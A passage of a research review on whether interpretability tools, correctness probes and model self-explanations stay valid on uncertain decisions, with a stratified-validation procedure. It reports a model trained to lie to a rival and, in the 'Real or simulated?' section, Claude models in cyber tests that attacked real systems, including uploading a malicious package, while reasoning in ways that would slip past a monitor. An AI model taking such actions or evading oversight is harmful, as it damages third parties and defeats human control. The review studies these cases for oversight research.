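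The ordinary probes had learned to predict success almost regardless of the question. On GPQA, Llama's ordinary probe for the state before the answer had a calibration error of 0.728 and a Brier score of 0.719. Predicting a 97.5% chance of success for every question would give a calibration error of 0.728 and a Brier score of 0.716.

Hager and colleagues also trained probes on questions that are ambiguous or have no answer, where the uncertainty is aleatoric. This didn't improve performance on the hard questions, where the uncertainty is mostly epistemic. A probe that detects unanswerable questions may therefore not detect answerable ones that the model can't solve.

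### Comparing the scores with a constant prediction

Brier scores on tests of different difficulty aren't directly comparable. If a model's accuracy is a, the best constant prediction is a itself, and that prediction's Brier score is a(1−a). For Phi-4 on GPQA, that is 0.551 × 0.449, or about 0.247. The ordinary probe scored 0.396 and the dropout probe 0.292, so both did worse than predicting a 55.1% chance of being correct for every answer.

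For the other two models, the constant scores 0.186 (Llama) and 0.219 (Gemma) on GPQA, and none of the probes Hager and colleagues tested there beat it. On MMLU-Pro, the dropout probes in the table beat the constant for Llama (0.219 against 0.232) and Phi-4 (0.206 against 0.218), but not for Gemma.

This baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the model's accuracy on the test questions, which nobody knows in advance. Predicting 50% every time doesn't require that knowledge and always scores 0.25. Llama's dropout probe beats that score on GPQA, but Phi-4's and Gemma's don't.

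With readings grouped into bins that share the same value, the Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + \text{miscalibration} - \text{separation}$$

A probe's Brier score depends on miscalibration, separation, and a term that depends only on the model's accuracy and is largest when accuracy is 50%. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probe's reading and the model's accuracy in each bin, and separation is how widely the bins' accuracies spread around the model's overall accuracy. From MMLU-Pro to GPQA, the accuracy term rises by 0.030 for Phi-4, while the Brier score of its ordinary probe rises by 0.131. The change in accuracy therefore accounts for about a quarter of the increase, and the rest comes from worse calibration or separation.

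The same adjustment makes the results on easy questions less impressive. On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, the three ordinary probes that read the state after the answer had Brier scores of 0.064, 0.020 and 0.028, almost the same as the constant predictions' scores of 0.066, 0.021 and 0.028.

AUROC, which doesn't depend directly on accuracy, also fell for the same ordinary probes, from 0.77 to 0.84 on ARC-Easy to 0.68 to 0.74 on MMLU-Pro and 0.49 to 0.69 on GPQA. Some of this fall may come from differences between the tests, since a probe can rank answers more easily when a test mixes simple and difficult questions. GPQA also had only 198 questions, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.04. Hager and colleagues compared datasets instead of sorting questions by the model's confidence. Their results show that probes trained on easy questions do poorly on hard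 ones, but the model may have answered some of the hard questions wrongly with high confidence.

### Uncertainty signals that probes can use

Probes do better when their training data includes many errors. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) trained probes to decide when a model that reads text in images should decline to answer, for example because it might misread a speed limit of 50 as 60. Each layer's hidden states had their own probe, and the best five probes voted. Abstention accuracy, the share of decisions to answer or decline that were right, was 7.6% higher than for the best alternative.

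They then tested their probes on four artificial sources of uncertainty: covering the text with white boxes, adding noise to the image, asking about text that wasn't there, and starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Average abstention accuracy was 0.825. This suggests the probes had learned something general, although a probe that always abstained would also score well if the changes made most answers wrong.

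Probes transferred less well between real datasets. A probe for Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.763 on the charts, maps and web pages it was trained on, but averaged 0.537 on three other datasets. Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement averaged 0.680 on those three.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) probed Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin ranked 614 answers to synthetic logic questions by their estimated chance of being correct and accepted the top 70%. When the ranking used simple features, such as length and token probabilities, 88.4% of the accepted answers were correct. Adding the hidden states raised this to 92.6%, reducing the number of errors from about 50 to about 32.

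That probe read the reasoning up to the final-answer line, by which point the model had often stated its conclusion. Kirin therefore trained another probe on only the first 48 tokens, using answers that hadn't stated a conclusion by then. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. But the probe could have succeeded by detecting which questions were difficult. On a second set of questions, a baseline that included features such as proof length reached 0.681, almost the same as the probe's 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no improvement.

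To hold difficulty fixed, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of the 73 pairs, so it had picked up more than difficulty. But a simple classifier that read the same 48 tokens of text did equally well, so the information was available without the activations.

Adding the early probe to a stronger baseline also made no measurable difference. The baseline used the agreement among four finished answers, their length and token probabilities, and the question's features. With the probe added, the average error rate across all levels of acceptance changed by −0.0004 (95% interval −0.0014 to 0.0005). The probe is faster, however, because it gives a reading before even one answer is complete.

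Even if a probe gives a usable signal, it may not be the best way to make a model abstain. In *BARREL*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to admit when they don't know an answer. On a measure that combines accuracy with honest refusals, Qwen3-8B scored 71.46% with this training and 58.94% with a method that used a probe.

### Errors the model makes with confidence

Correctness probes may do worst on errors that come from strong but misleading associations. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The answer "Chicago" is wrong but draws on a real association between Obama and Chicago. For an obscure person, a model may just name a plausible city.

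Cheang and colleagues separated associated from unassociated errors by blocking the attention that carries information about the person named in the prompt to the end of the prompt. If this changed the output more than it did for an average correct answer, they classed the error as associated. For Llama-3-8B, methods that used the model's internal signals distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true.

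An overall score can hide this weakness because Llama made 7,381 unassociated errors and only 1,406 associated ones. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones would have a combined AUROC of 0.85. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects but only 1% of answers about the least popular, so they could be more common in everyday use than in this dataset.

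In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured confidence directly, rather than reliance on an association. They looked for questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked plainly but got wrong after the prompt changed. The model was highly certain in 9% to 43% of these errors, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty. Some methods for reducing errors worked well on average but failed disproportionately on these high-certainty errors. A method based on a probe trained specifically on them did 1% to 5% better than general-purpose methods.

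Probes can sometimes detect confident errors. In Kirin's logic experiment, 1,855 answers agreed with every other readable answer to the same question, and 36 of them were wrong. The early probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69, though the 95% interval is wide (0.60 to 0.77) because there were so few errors.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A truth probe with two outputs has to label every statement true or false, or give a number in between. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested such probes on statements that a model can have no evidence for or against because they are about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The tests covered 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters and used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

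The two-way probes could abstain through conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to work out which labels are plausible for a new statement. A statement counted as "neither" unless exactly one label was plausible. Even so, the probes frequently and confidently classified invented statements as true or false. Probes trained on all three classes did much better. Their directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, so a low score for truth isn't necessarily evidence of falsehood.

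This is a serious failure for two-way probes, but the invented statements are only weak evidence of how probes work when a model is unsure. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definition of "neither" also covers contested claims, on which the evidence conflicts, but they didn't test any. A three-way probe could also succeed by recognising made-up words. They acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether the invented statements represent how models handle real unknown or ambiguous facts.

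Probe results also depend on how the training statements are labelled. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) retrained truth probes after relabelling as true some statements that had been labelled neither true nor false. They counted how many true statements the probe no longer classified as true. Across 21 models, relabelling invented statements generally caused more of these reversals than relabelling familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". An exploratory analysis found that the reversed statements often involved ambiguity, technical terms or obscure concepts. This is consistent with probe readings being less stable where the model is less sure, but the researchers varied the familiarity of the relabelled statements, not the model's confidence in the statements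 they tested.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) altered its test statements to be less and less like text the models had probably seen in training. It concluded that models' representations of truth depend on a statement's superficial resemblance to that text. Unfamiliar wording could therefore make a truth probe less accurate even when the model has learned the fact. These studies group statements by how the researchers constructed them, so they don't show how a truth probe's accuracy changes with the model's confidence in real, doubtful claims.

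### Misleading readings caused by the training contexts

A truth probe can also give completely wrong readings when the model shows no sign of uncertainty. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards lied to the rival on every trial.

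A probe trained on conversations with both the ally and the rival had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true value in conversations with the rival, so the true value was readable from the model's activations. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on the same activations. It ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, as if the model had replaced the truth with the lie.

The ally conversations can't distinguish the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two are always the same. With the rival they are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the required answer must rank the truth backwards:

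$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Training on both kinds of conversation also doubled the number of examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Because the prompt states the secret value, the better probe may only be detecting a copy of it.

Jayabahu found a similar problem when comparing prompts. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on the rival conversations, while a probe trained on a different prompt scored 0.986. Both were perfectly accurate on the ally conversations, so the usual validation would not have revealed the difference. Across the trained and instructed models, uncertainty, measured as the average entropy of the answers to rivals, didn't predict which probes would give reversed readings.

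Truth probes could misread uncertain statements if they are trained only on well-known facts and obvious falsehoods, because the true statements in such a set are usually also the ones the model finds likely. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* acknowledges that its truth probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief. A probe that tracks likelihood would do well on clear cases but score surprising truths low and plausible falsehoods high. To find out which property a probe tracks, researchers would have to test it on true statements the model finds unlikely and false ones it finds likely.

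## When weaker explanations become a blind spot for oversight

SHAP, circuits and correctness probes all did worse on uncertain or difficult cases in at least some experiments. That creates a systematic blind spot only if reviewers see uncertain cases more often than confident ones, the tool is less valid on those uncertain cases, and reviewers can't tell when it has failed. If reviewers saw a typical mix of cases, the tool's average score would reflect how well it works on the cases they review.

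### How a review queue changes the average

Suppose 10% of the bank's decisions are uncertain, and its tool gives a valid explanation for 95% of confident decisions and 60% of uncertain ones. Its average validity is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.915$$

The bank could truthfully report 91.5%. But if 80% of the decisions in its review queue are uncertain, the validity there is

$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.60 = 0.67$$

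To fill the queue this way, the bank has to review uncertain decisions at 36 times the rate of confident ones, for example half of the uncertain decisions and about 1.4% of the confident ones. Of every 100 explanations in the queue, 33 are invalid, and 32 of those concern uncertain decisions. Knowing these rates is only limited help to the reviewer, because ignoring the explanation of every uncertain decision would avoid the 32 invalid ones but also discard 48 valid ones.

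Interpretability tools can also work better when the model is uncertain, because some errors, including some in attribution patching, grow with the model's confidence. If a tool were valid on 60% of confident decisions and 95% of uncertain ones, it would be valid on 63.5% of decisions overall but 88% of those in the same queue.

Whether review queues contain mostly uncertain cases depends on how the cases are chosen. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that use a model's internal signals to decide whether to return its answer or escalate the case. These systems are designed to escalate uncertain cases, though they may send them to another model instead of a person. Legal duties can also cover confident decisions. American creditors must give reasons to applicants they refuse, whether the model was 51% or 99% confident in the refusal.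 Orgad and colleagues also cite European data protection law, which requires safeguards, including a right to human intervention, for automated decisions with significant effects. If cases are reviewed because they have significant effects or because someone complained, the queue could contain many confident decisions.

### Errors that never reach review

Overseers need explanations of confident decisions as well as uncertain ones. Each confident decision is less likely to be wrong, but there are far more of them. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 decisions, and its model is right on 60% of the 1,000 uncertain ones and 97% of the 9,000 confident ones. The model then makes 400 errors on uncertain decisions and 270 on confident ones, so a bank that reviews only uncertain decisions will miss about 40% of the errors.

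Miscalibration makes this worse. Suppose 200 of the uncertain applicants are unlike anyone in the training data, and the model's decisions about them have 95% confidence but only 60% accuracy. These applicants then leave the review queue, so another 80 errors go unreviewed, bringing the unreviewed share to more than half of all errors. The tool's reported validity on "confident" decisions may also fall, because that group now includes applicants unlike those in the training data.

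People seem to have trouble with confident errors even when they see them. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) compared ways of presenting AI advice. When the AI was confident and wrong, people who saw its confidence did significantly worse than people using either of two designs that also considered the person's estimated chance of being right. A high confidence score discourages people from checking the answer again and catching the mistake.

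An explanation may therefore be more useful for a confident error than for a near-tie. A reviewer who sees 51% confidence already has a reason to doubt the output. When a model is 99% confident in a wrong refusal, the only visible clue might be an attribution showing that the model relied on something irrelevant.

### Real or simulated?

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve hidden information from a target machine. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Each model had to decide what it was dealing with, and most of the evidence was against the answer it acted on.

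In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic later showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model described new evidence as part of the simulation at 72% of its actions, clearly treated it as real at only 1%, and didn't address the question at the rest.

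Anthropic also replayed the incident up to a chosen point and asked the model for the probability that its target was real. In one reply it gave 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% or less when asked why it was going ahead anyway. A system that used this number to measure doubt, and sent only doubtful decisions to human reviewers, would have treated the decision as confident and let it through. The written reasoning would probably also have misled one of Anthropic's own monitors, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions.

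Tools that read the model's internal state detected slightly more doubt than its text contained. One tool compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. It detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in a matched comparison. Another tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the description contained a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own, partly because the autoencoder's descriptions can include fabricated content. The 19% rate would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for a run in which the environment really was a simulation.

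Changing the evidence and rerunning the model revealed more about what the decision depended on. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the system was real made it write that the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%. But it still took the next step in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. An explanation of why the model called its surroundings simulated would therefore have left out much of why it acted. The belief still mattered, because when Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route.

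Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, so "real or simulated" was the wrong contrast for explaining its behaviour. A record showing that the business had existed for years hardly changed how often the model acted against it (67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record). A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%. A tool explaining why the model thought the company was real could have been perfectly faithful without helping anyone understand the attack.

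A third model, which Anthropic has not released, spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it had reached was real, and firmly concluded that it was a replica. But it reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays of that stretch, so by that measure the decision was fairly uncertain.

These incidents are strong evidence that a dangerous decision can look confident. We can't learn much from them about whether interpretability tools work worse when a model is uncertain, because Anthropic didn't compare the tools' accuracy at different levels of confidence, and nobody has an independent measure of how unsure the models were.

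### Rules that decide which kidneys to defer

One way to avoid unfaithful explanations is to let a model decide only by rules that people can read. In October 2026, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues tried this in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* for allocating kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Organisations normally offer a kidney to patients in order of priority, but a kidney that is hard to place may deteriorate before anyone accepts it. Offering it out of sequence can save it, but it means passing over patients higher on the list.

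Two interpretable models, a decision tree and a short set of rules extracted from a random forest, predict whether someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. With the costs the researchers chose, going out of sequence is the better action when the probability of this is below two-thirds. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for the share of kidneys matching it that are accepted within the first 100 offers, and a model recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds. The system follows a model's recommendation if the other model agrees or abstains, and defers the case if the models disagree or both abstain.

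The table compares the rules with XGBoost on 21,574 test kidneys. XGBoost is more accurate but too complex to read. Accuracy here means predicting what happened in the historical records.

| Recommendation | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of XGBoost | Extra cost of using the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, same action | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% | 4.8% |
| Decision tree only | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% | 28.0% |
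| Rule set only | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% | 20.0% |
| Deferred | 6.5% | – | 70.4% | – |

The rules resolved 93.5% of cases, and the average decision cost was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost alone. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one model made a recommendation. The deferred cases added no extra cost because XGBoost stood in for the human reviewers.

None of this shows that SHAP or circuit analysis fails on uncertain cases. Those methods explain a model after the fact and may misdescribe it, whereas these rules are the model, so they explain its decisions faithfully even in close cases. The decisions themselves are worse when cases are uncertain, so if a hospital switched to readable rules, most of the loss in decision quality would fall on the less certain kidneys.

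The study also shows that a review queue can miss the hardest cases. XGBoost did better on the deferred kidneys, in both accuracy and cost, than on those for which only one model made a recommendation. The system had therefore failed to defer many of the hardest cases, probably because its intervals measure certainty about a rule's average rather than about a particular kidney. One rule has an interval from 0.499 to 0.663, just below the two-thirds threshold, so the tree confidently recommends going out of sequence. Yet at least half of the kidneys that fit this rule would probably find a taker within 100 offers. Pollack and colleagues suggest that such cases may have more aleatoric uncertainty, so a system that defers only when the data are too thin will leave them out of review.

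### What people do with explanations of doubtful advice

Experiments on whether reviewers can tell when a tool has failed mostly measure whether people can tell that the AI's advice is wrong, which is slightly different. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people judge beer or book reviews, or answer logic questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

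People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't significantly improve their performance compared with showing them the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

That kind of persuasion does the most damage on uncertain cases. Suppose explanations raise people's accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI is right and lower it by 10 when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right on 95% of confident cases and 60% of uncertain ones, explanations would raise accuracy by about 2.4 points on confident cases and lower it by 2.2 points on uncertain ones. If one case in ten were uncertain, the explanations would look helpful on average, but they would lower accuracy in the queue that is 80% uncertain.

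An obvious response is to show the case for both leading answers. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words in beer reviews that supported either verdict. One review ended negatively, and a person who saw highlights only for the predicted verdict could easily have stopped reading after the first sentence. Highlighting both sides made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they did better overall with an explanation of the top answer alone.

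The researchers therefore designed an adaptive version that explains only the top answer when the AI is confident and also explains the alternative when it isn't. Human–AI teams were not significantly more accurate with this version than with the other kinds of explanation. Some evidence suggested that people's agreement with the AI moved in the right direction, so the idea remains plausible but unproven.

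The explanations in the pilot were probably faithful, because they came from the weights of a simple linear classifier. People still followed wrong advice more often when they saw the explanations. Better interpretability tools alone wouldn't fix that. The pilot also can't show whether people would notice an unfaithful explanation.

Other experiments are similarly discouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes one in which confidence scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence advice than low-confidence advice but didn't improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Sending a close decision to a person helps only if the person knows something the model doesn't. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's average confidence rating hardly changed when they saw the AI's prediction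 (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 when they also saw an explanation, even though the explanation didn't make them more accurate than the prediction alone.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a fact-checking experiment that compared advice with high and low AI certainty. Participants saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or neither. The type of explanation didn't change how confident they were or how much they felt they had relied on the AI.

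*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a more encouraging result in a question-answering task. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%, while the AI's confidence did not strongly predict switching. One possible reason is that people can check a cited clue against the question, which they can't do with a SHAP value or a circuit.

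A reviewer might notice that a tool gives a different answer each time. Orgad and colleagues warn that explanations that vary with the random seed undermine trust, though that variation would at least be a useful warning in a doubtful case. But a repeatable explanation can still be wrong, as with SHAP when its background data is summarised. None of these experiments appears to have asked people to tell faithful explanations of close decisions from unfaithful ones, so the claim that reviewers would be fooled remains largely an assumption.

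### Whether a model's own explanation can fill the gap

A language model can also explain its answer in words. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help predict how the model will answer similar questions. They asked 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had each model explain its answer and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. Five predictor models then guessed each model's answer to a similar question, with and without seeing its explanation.

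The table pools all the models. The last column is the gain as a share of the largest possible gain, calculated from the pooled figures.

| Stated confidence | Share of predictions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain (points) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 67.4% | 79.4% | 11.9 | 37% |
| Medium | 58% | 68.6% | 78.8% | 10.2 | 32% |
| Low | 2% | 59.4% | 63.9% | 4.5 | 11% |

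Explanations helped at every confidence level, and for all eight proprietary models they helped more at high confidence than at medium. The gain was 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium for Claude Opus 4.5, and 11.5 at high and 9.1 at medium for GPT-5.2. Open models showed no consistent pattern. Qwen3-8B, for example, gained more at medium confidence (11.7 points) than at high (9.2).

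The low-confidence figure is the weakest part of this evidence. Models rarely chose that rating, and the two smallest models may have given many of the low ratings, as their narrow error ranges suggest. The drop may partly reflect which models chose "low" rather than what happens when a given model becomes less sure.

Randomness could also account for some of the decline. If a model would answer "yes" in 60% of runs, nobody can predict a single run with more than 60% accuracy, however good the explanation is. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this limits Qwen3-32B's explanations to 77.8% of the possible gain. The explanations achieved 35.6%, so most of the shortfall had another cause. But the estimate covers all confidence levels together, and the limit is probably lower where the model is less sure.

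A more basic problem is that the models' confidence ratings didn't track accuracy. The models were right on 57.3% of questions when they reported high confidence, 58.1% at medium and 67.8% at low. The study therefore shows that explanations stay useful when a model reports less confidence, but the model's top two answers aren't necessarily close in those cases.

One of its examples does look like a near-tie. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should continue ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited the equal numbers and a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. All five predictors had relied on the stated principle and wrongly predicted that it would continue. Explanations misled all five predictors in this way in roughly 6% to 15%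 of cases, depending on the model.

In another dilemma with equal deaths on both sides, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily. That may be the most faithful explanation of a true tie, but it gives a predictor little information. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't account for explanations that express uncertainty.

Much of the benefit also doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. Explanations from a different family of models that had given the same answer were almost as useful. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations achieved 35.9% of the possible gain, and the substitutes achieved 31.7%. When a model explains a close decision, the reviewer is mostly reading reasons that another capable model might have given for the same answer.

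*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports that GPT models often expressed very high confidence in their explanations on mathematical and common-sense questions, and that this stated confidence was an unreliable guide to whether the explanations could be trusted. Explanations that stayed the same when the researchers paraphrased the question or sampled the model again tended to be more faithful. A reviewer could therefore learn more by rewording the question a few times than by asking the model how sure it is.

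## How to measure and report a tool's validity by model confidence

A reviewer can discount a tool's explanations of close decisions only if someone has measured how often those explanations fail. Stratified validation groups test cases by model confidence and measures the tool's validity in each group. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on choices the tester makes before running the tool.

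### A procedure in six steps

1. Choose the measure of uncertainty and write down exactly how to compute it. For a language model this includes the prompt. Kim and Kang show that either token probabilities or stated confidence can look like the better signal for the same answers, depending on how researchers compare them.

2. Fix the boundaries between groups before producing any explanations, so that nobody can move them to improve the result. Fixed numbers are easier to compare than equal-sized thirds. When Florez-Zela split pedestrian detections into thirds, the lowest third ended at a confidence of 0.284 in PIE and 0.164 in JAAD. A detection at 0.2 therefore counted as low-confidence in one dataset and as middling in the other.

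3. Include close decisions and wrong ones. Florez-Zela kept detections with a confidence as low as 0.001, because the usual cut-off would have removed many of the weak ones. But the study covered only pedestrians that the detector found, which left out 27% of those sampled from PIE and 21% of those from JAAD. A missed pedestrian is the most dangerous error a detector can make.

4. Match the groups on output strength if the validity score depends on it, as deletion scores do. This works when outputs of the same strength can differ in margin, or in how far several versions of the model agree. Matching is impossible for a two-way decision grouped by margin, because a smaller margin always means a weaker output. The tester then needs a score that doesn't depend on the scale of the output, such as one that places each explanation between the worst and best possible rankings.

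5. Compare the tool with a random baseline in every group. If random features pass a test 50% of the time, a tool that passes 60% of the time has found little. Stability also needs a baseline. Hwang and colleagues generated sets of five rankings by randomly perturbing a shared order. Only 0.2% of these sets disagreed as much as the five SHAP explanations of the German Credit applicant with a 94% probability of bad credit. For the median applicant in that dataset, the figure was 68%. The amount of perturbation is the researchers' choice, so these figures give a scale and not a pass mark.

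6. Report the number of cases and an interval for each group, and allow for the number of comparisons. Five independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Florez-Zela used the Holm correction, which requires the smallest of five p-values to be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on.

### How many cases each group needs

Suppose a share p of the explanations in a group is valid. To estimate p to within E, with 95% confidence, the tester needs about

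$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

cases. The number is largest when p is 0.5, which is the safe assumption before any testing. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points then takes about 96 cases per group, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 384. The groups of 50 that Mikriukov and colleagues used would give a rate to within only 14 points.

Comparing two groups takes more cases because both estimates contain error. With 96 cases in each group, the difference between them is uncertain by about 14 points. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap, such as 45% against 55%, needs about 390 cases per group.

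The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If all 96 explanations in a group are valid, it gives an interval of zero width, although the true failure rate could still be 3%. Other standard intervals, such as Wilson's, avoid this problem.

Random sampling fills the uncertain group inefficiently. If one decision in twenty is uncertain, the tester would have to draw about 1,900 decisions to get 96 uncertain ones, and about 7,700 to get 384. It is more efficient to sample each group separately, then weight each group's result by its actual share of all decisions when calculating the average.

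These numbers refer to separate inputs. Ten runs of a tool on the same input are not ten independent cases, and an interval calculated as if they were will usually be too narrow. The simplest fix is to calculate the interval by resampling whole inputs, each with all its runs.

The computing time is often manageable. Hwang and colleagues' SHAP run took 24 hours for 9,000 applicants, or about ten seconds each. At that rate, five runs on each of 384 applicants would take about five hours per group.

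### What to group by

| Grouping variable | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | One run and access to the output scores | Unfamiliar inputs that the model classifies confidently; conflict in which one side wins clearly |
| Epistemic uncertainty | Several versions of the model, or an approximation to them | Near-ties on which all versions agree |
| Agreement across samples | Repeated runs and a way to recognise equivalent answers | Errors that the model makes every time |
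| Stated confidence | One extra question to the model | Doubt that the model doesn't put into words |

The margin is the natural choice for a classifier such as the bank's, but it doesn't show how much evidence conflicts. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave language models biomedical questions with documents that supported the correct or the incorrect answer. When the prompt contained only an incorrect document, adding a correct one in front of it made four of the models more certain, even though the documents now conflicted. Adding an incorrect document to a correct one did lower the average margin, by 2.40 if the correct document came first and by 3.79 if it came second.

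Epistemic uncertainty is useful only if it varies enough between inputs. Mikriukov and colleagues check this by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. For their random forests, this ratio was 1.57 for beans and 1.44 for rice but only 0.50 for wine, which they attribute to subjective quality ratings. Because of this lower ratio, splitting the wines into thirds produces groups that differ less in uncertainty. For boosted trees, they used the uncertainty of a separate random forest, which they warn could mislead where the two models' decision boundaries differ.

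Agreement across samples suits language models that reason before answering, because the final tokens can have high probability in each run even when the answer changes between runs. But this measure is noisy. If a model gives its usual answer 80% of the time, the agreement among ten samples has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so many questions will end up in the wrong confidence group by chance. These errors tend to make the groups look more alike than they are.

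Stated confidence is the easiest measure to collect and usually the worst. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A test of 1,000 questions would then have fewer than 100 answers across all the lower confidence levels. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models tend to overstate their confidence. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), asking repeatedly and combining the samples worked better than a single rating in most settings, and explicit numbers were better calibrated than hedging words.

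Mayne and colleagues published one of the few breakdowns of explanation quality by confidence. They give a count and an interval for each level of stated confidence, as a good report should. However, the 7,862 predictions in their "low" group represent far fewer independent cases, because five predictors judged the same explanations.

Near-ties with weak evidence should be kept separate from near-ties with conflicting evidence, whatever the grouping variable, because the result for a combined group depends on the mix. Suppose a tool is valid on 40% of weak-evidence cases and 90% of conflicting-evidence cases. It will be valid on 65% of a validation set with equal numbers of each. But if 80% of the near-ties that reach reviewers have weak evidence, the tool will be valid on only 50% of the near-ties they see.

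*Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance* (2023) builds a similar distinction into an image classifier. The classifier separates ignorance from confusion between known classes, such as "dog" and "wolf" for a photograph of a husky.

For an existing model, the tester has to estimate how much evidence there is on each side without using the tool under test, which would be circular. Removing features one at a time and adding up the sizes of the resulting changes gives a rough independent estimate. With a language model, the tester can also supply irrelevant documents to create cases with little evidence, or contradictory documents to create cases with conflicting evidence, and then keep only the prompts where the margin is small.

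Splitting cases by every variable at once quickly increases the number needed. Three levels of margin, two levels of epistemic uncertainty and two kinds of evidence make 12 groups, which would require 4,608 cases at 384 per group. Splitting only the near-ties by type of evidence makes more sense.

### Random models and rival explanations

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability tools make similar mistakes, and recommends running each tool on copies of the model with random weights. If the tool scores as well on the copies, its result on the real model isn't evidence of anything the model learned. With B random copies, the p-value is

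$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well as the real model}}{B + 1}$$

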